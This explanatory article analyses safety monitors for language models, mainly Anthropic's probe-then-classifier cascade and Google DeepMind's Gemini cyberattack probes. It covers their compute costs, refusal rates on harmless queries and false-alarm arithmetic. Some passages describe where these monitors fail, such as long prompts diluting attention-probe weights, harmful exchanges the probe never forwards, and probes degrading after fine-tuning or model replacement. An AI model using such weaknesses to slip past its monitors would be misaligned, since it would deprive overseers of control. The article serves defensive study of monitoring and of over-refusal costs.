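Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate models that checked users' messages and Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these models increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

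The 2026 successor works in two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's messages and Claude's answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores, before any sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a cut-off of zero, Claude would carry on writing.

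Anthropic tried this system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores live requests without acting on them, so developers can count the refusals it would cause before users receive any. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would mean about 500 refusals per million exchanges.

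Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. But that figure includes every flagged query, and some of those may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower. The rate probably also varies a lot between users. In tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist may get refusals far more often than the average user. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 39% chance of at least one refusal if the errors are independent.

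The estimate of roughly 1% extra compute is for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, not for the model in the shadow deployment. The percentage would be higher for a smaller main model, because the classifier would use the same amount of compute and the main model would use less.

### Why the published figures differ

The ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold reduction in compute. Elsewhere, Anthropic's researchers report 0.05% and a reduction of about 40-fold. The two sets of figures describe different systems, as their own comparison makes clear:

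| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The conference abstract describes the system in the third row, which uses 5.4 times less compute than the most expensive design (150/27.8). The final system, in the last row, uses about 43 times less than that design (150/3.5) and about 29 times less than the previous generation. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, the final system would add 3.5% of that, or 0.8%, which fits the estimate of roughly 1%.

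Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut compute by a factor of eight, but the refusal rate was higher by 140 per million queries. Part of that difference may come from changes in traffic, since the company didn't measure all the systems over the same period.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier study with different traffic. In the table, where the researchers ran their own version of the older design, refusals fell by 32%, from 0.073% to 0.050%. This is probably closer to what the new design achieved.

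### Gemini probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training on prompts that long was 22 times as expensive, so they looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

One candidate was the attention probe, which computes a weight for each token from its activations and uses those weights to average the token scores. The probe scales the weights to sum to one, so a long prompt dilutes them. If one harmful token has a weight of 150 before scaling and every harmless token has a weight of 1, the harmful token gets 13% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.02% in a 900,000-token prompt.

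A MultiMax probe uses the highest token score instead of an average, so extra text can't lower the result. But every additional harmless token is another chance of a high score. The researchers' preferred design takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages.

The table shows error rates for probes trained on short prompts, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked directly whether a prompt is an attack.

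| Detector | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.0% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| Attention within windows (preferred) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

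Kramár and colleagues say that the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but in these results it raised none and missed most of the attacks. The false alarm rates for ordinary long prompts come from 812 examples, so the preferred probe's rate of 1.2% is about ten false alarms. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.6% to 2.3%.

The researchers chose the threshold by giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The preferred probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about it, so students and security staff would face most of the false alarms. Lowering the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 cut false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.2%, but raised the share of short attacks that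 the probe missed from 8.6% to 16.7%.

### Pairing the Gemini probe with a prompted model

The Gemini cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. For scores in between, a prompted Gemini model decides. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They give the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars are wide and most overlap.

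Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends every case with a high score to the classifier. That uses compute on clear cases, but it gives the probe's confident mistakes a second check, which the Gemini design does not.

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't report how often those probes flag live traffic or what happens to the requests they flag. Their experiments cover only prompts, so they don't show how often a probe would interrupt an answer.

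### No published test of unchanged text

Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Anthropic report comparing the model's answers with the probe on and off. Both describe probes that only reuse activations the model already computes. As proved earlier, such probes leave the next-token probabilities unchanged apart from rounding.

The amount of data a server has to handle depends on how many layers the probe reads. The Gemini probe reads one middle layer, whereas Anthropic's default probe reads all of them. In a model with 46 layers and activations of length 4,096, a probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. But the activations it reads take up about 377 KB per token, at two bytes per value. If the server has to store or move them, batching could change. A shadow deployment would be a convenient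 time to run the replay test described earlier.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A read-only head can still cost users good answers if the system withholds whatever it flags. Obeso and colleagues tested their abstention rule on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, while the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For 1,000 questions, this works out as follows:

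| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the rule | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The rule removed 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones. Those 116 were more than half of the answers the model would have got right. By comparison, the smaller Llama model lost about a tenth of its correct answers on MMLU with Obeso and colleagues' most damaging adapter, which was trained without a penalty.

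Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. The rule gains 454c points and loses 116, so it helps whenever c is above about 0.26. Most users would probably accept a value that high for hard factual questions.

On easier questions, the same rule could do far more harm than good. If the model got 950 of 1,000 questions right and the rule withheld the same proportions of right and wrong answers as on SimpleQA, it would remove 41 wrong answers and 520 right ones. The penalty for a wrong answer would then have to be nearly 13 points for the rule to break even. The real result would probably be better, because a good detector should give lower scores to facts the model knows well. Developers should still choose the threshold on questions that resemble their users' questions.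 They could also mark the doubtful words instead of withholding the answer, so users would still see the 116 right answers.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

The same problem is much worse for harmful requests, because they are usually rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the detector has a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches every harmful request, only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

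For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. A rate that low is hard to measure on an ordinary test set, since 10,000 harmless prompts would produce one false alarm on average. Live traffic provides a large enough sample, which is another reason to run a shadow deployment.

Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct, so at least 80% would be mistakes. The company doesn't report how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

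A cascade makes most false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic explains that the first stage can have a high false positive rate because its alarms lead to a closer check instead of a refusal. In the shadow deployment, the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. A second stage clears fewer false alarms if it makes the same mistakes as the first, but Anthropic says its probe and separate classifiers complement each other.

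A cascade can miss harmful exchanges at either stage. If the probe sends 95% of harmful exchanges to the classifier and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches only 85.5%. The classifier never receives the other 5%, so developers need to set the probe's threshold low.

### False alarms that build up over an answer

A head that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless tokens, and one flag is enough to stop an answer. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless 1,000-token answers that it stops is

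1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

For 10,000-token answers, the share rises to 63%.

False alarms aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and some subjects trigger more false alarms than others. At a rate of 0.01% per token, 1,000-token answers contain 0.1 false alarms each on average, so at most 10% of answers are stopped, however the false alarms are distributed. If they come in runs of ten, the share is closer to 1%. If a few answers have every token flagged and the rest have none, it is only 0.01%. Because the same per-token rate can produce such different shares, developers should count stopped answers directly.

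The Gemini results show that false positives build up as prompts get longer and that the errors are not independent. The moving-average probe flagged 1.0% of ordinary short prompts and 13.6% of ordinary long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If the short prompts had about 4,000 tokens each, independent errors would have raised the rate for long prompts to about 90%.

Anthropic's researchers reduced isolated false alarms by changing how they trained their probe. They averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens and changed the loss. Their labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin in the same way. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards one half. The new loss gives each token a weight proportional to

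e^(average score)

so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can then give the shared opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty. This suits a system in which one alarm stops everything that follows. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the smoothing and the weighted loss were crucial to the probe's performance.

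### Keeping a probe working when the model changes

Fine-tuning a model can degrade its existing probes, though rounding the weights does little harm to most of them. Duan therefore recommends retesting monitors by default after any training that changes the weights, starting with those most likely to have degraded. Duan recommends retraining the monitors with labels only if label-free repairs fail.

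Replacing the model altogether is harder, because the new one may have activations of a different length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe a way to reuse a probe in this case. They choose a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. For each text x that the monitor has to judge, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x) and compute its angle to the vector of every anchor a:

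angle = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) )

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 numbers regardless of the model's size, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without new labels.

With AUC averaged within each type of task, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' margin above chance (0.5). For detecting unsafe answers, the average AUC was 0.912 for probes trained on the same model and 0.850 for transferred ones, so the transferred probes kept 0.350 of a 0.412 margin, or 85%. They kept 88% when predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct. These figures also depend on choosing the best source probe by testing the candidates on other models with labelled data.

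As in earlier comparisons, AUC understates the loss of recall at a fixed threshold. In a related safety test with small neural-network probes, transfer lowered AUC from 0.941 to 0.840 and recall at a 10% false positive rate from 82% to 61%.

Some transfers failed completely. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, probes from all five other models did little better than chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. For mathematics, the AUC on GPT-OSS-20B was 0.524, compared with about 0.785 for a probe trained on it. The safety probes also did poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, with AUCs of 0.575 and 0.669 on two datasets, though the lower figure is very uncertain because the newer models rarely gave unsafe answers on that dataset. A developer can't tell which transfers have failed without some labelled examples from the new model, which removes part of the method's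 advantage.

The method looks more reliable for updates to the same model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals with LoRA adapters. In the smaller model, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC and anchored probes lost 3 to 4. In the larger model, ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points and anchored probes lost about 1 point or less. The comparison somewhat favours the anchored probes, because each combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over six single-layer probes.

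For a monitor that checks only requests, training a new probe may be simpler. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on the model, so the old labels remain valid. Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 training prompts, which a developer could quickly run through an updated model. Labels for invented facts describe a particular model's answers, so a new model may need new labels.
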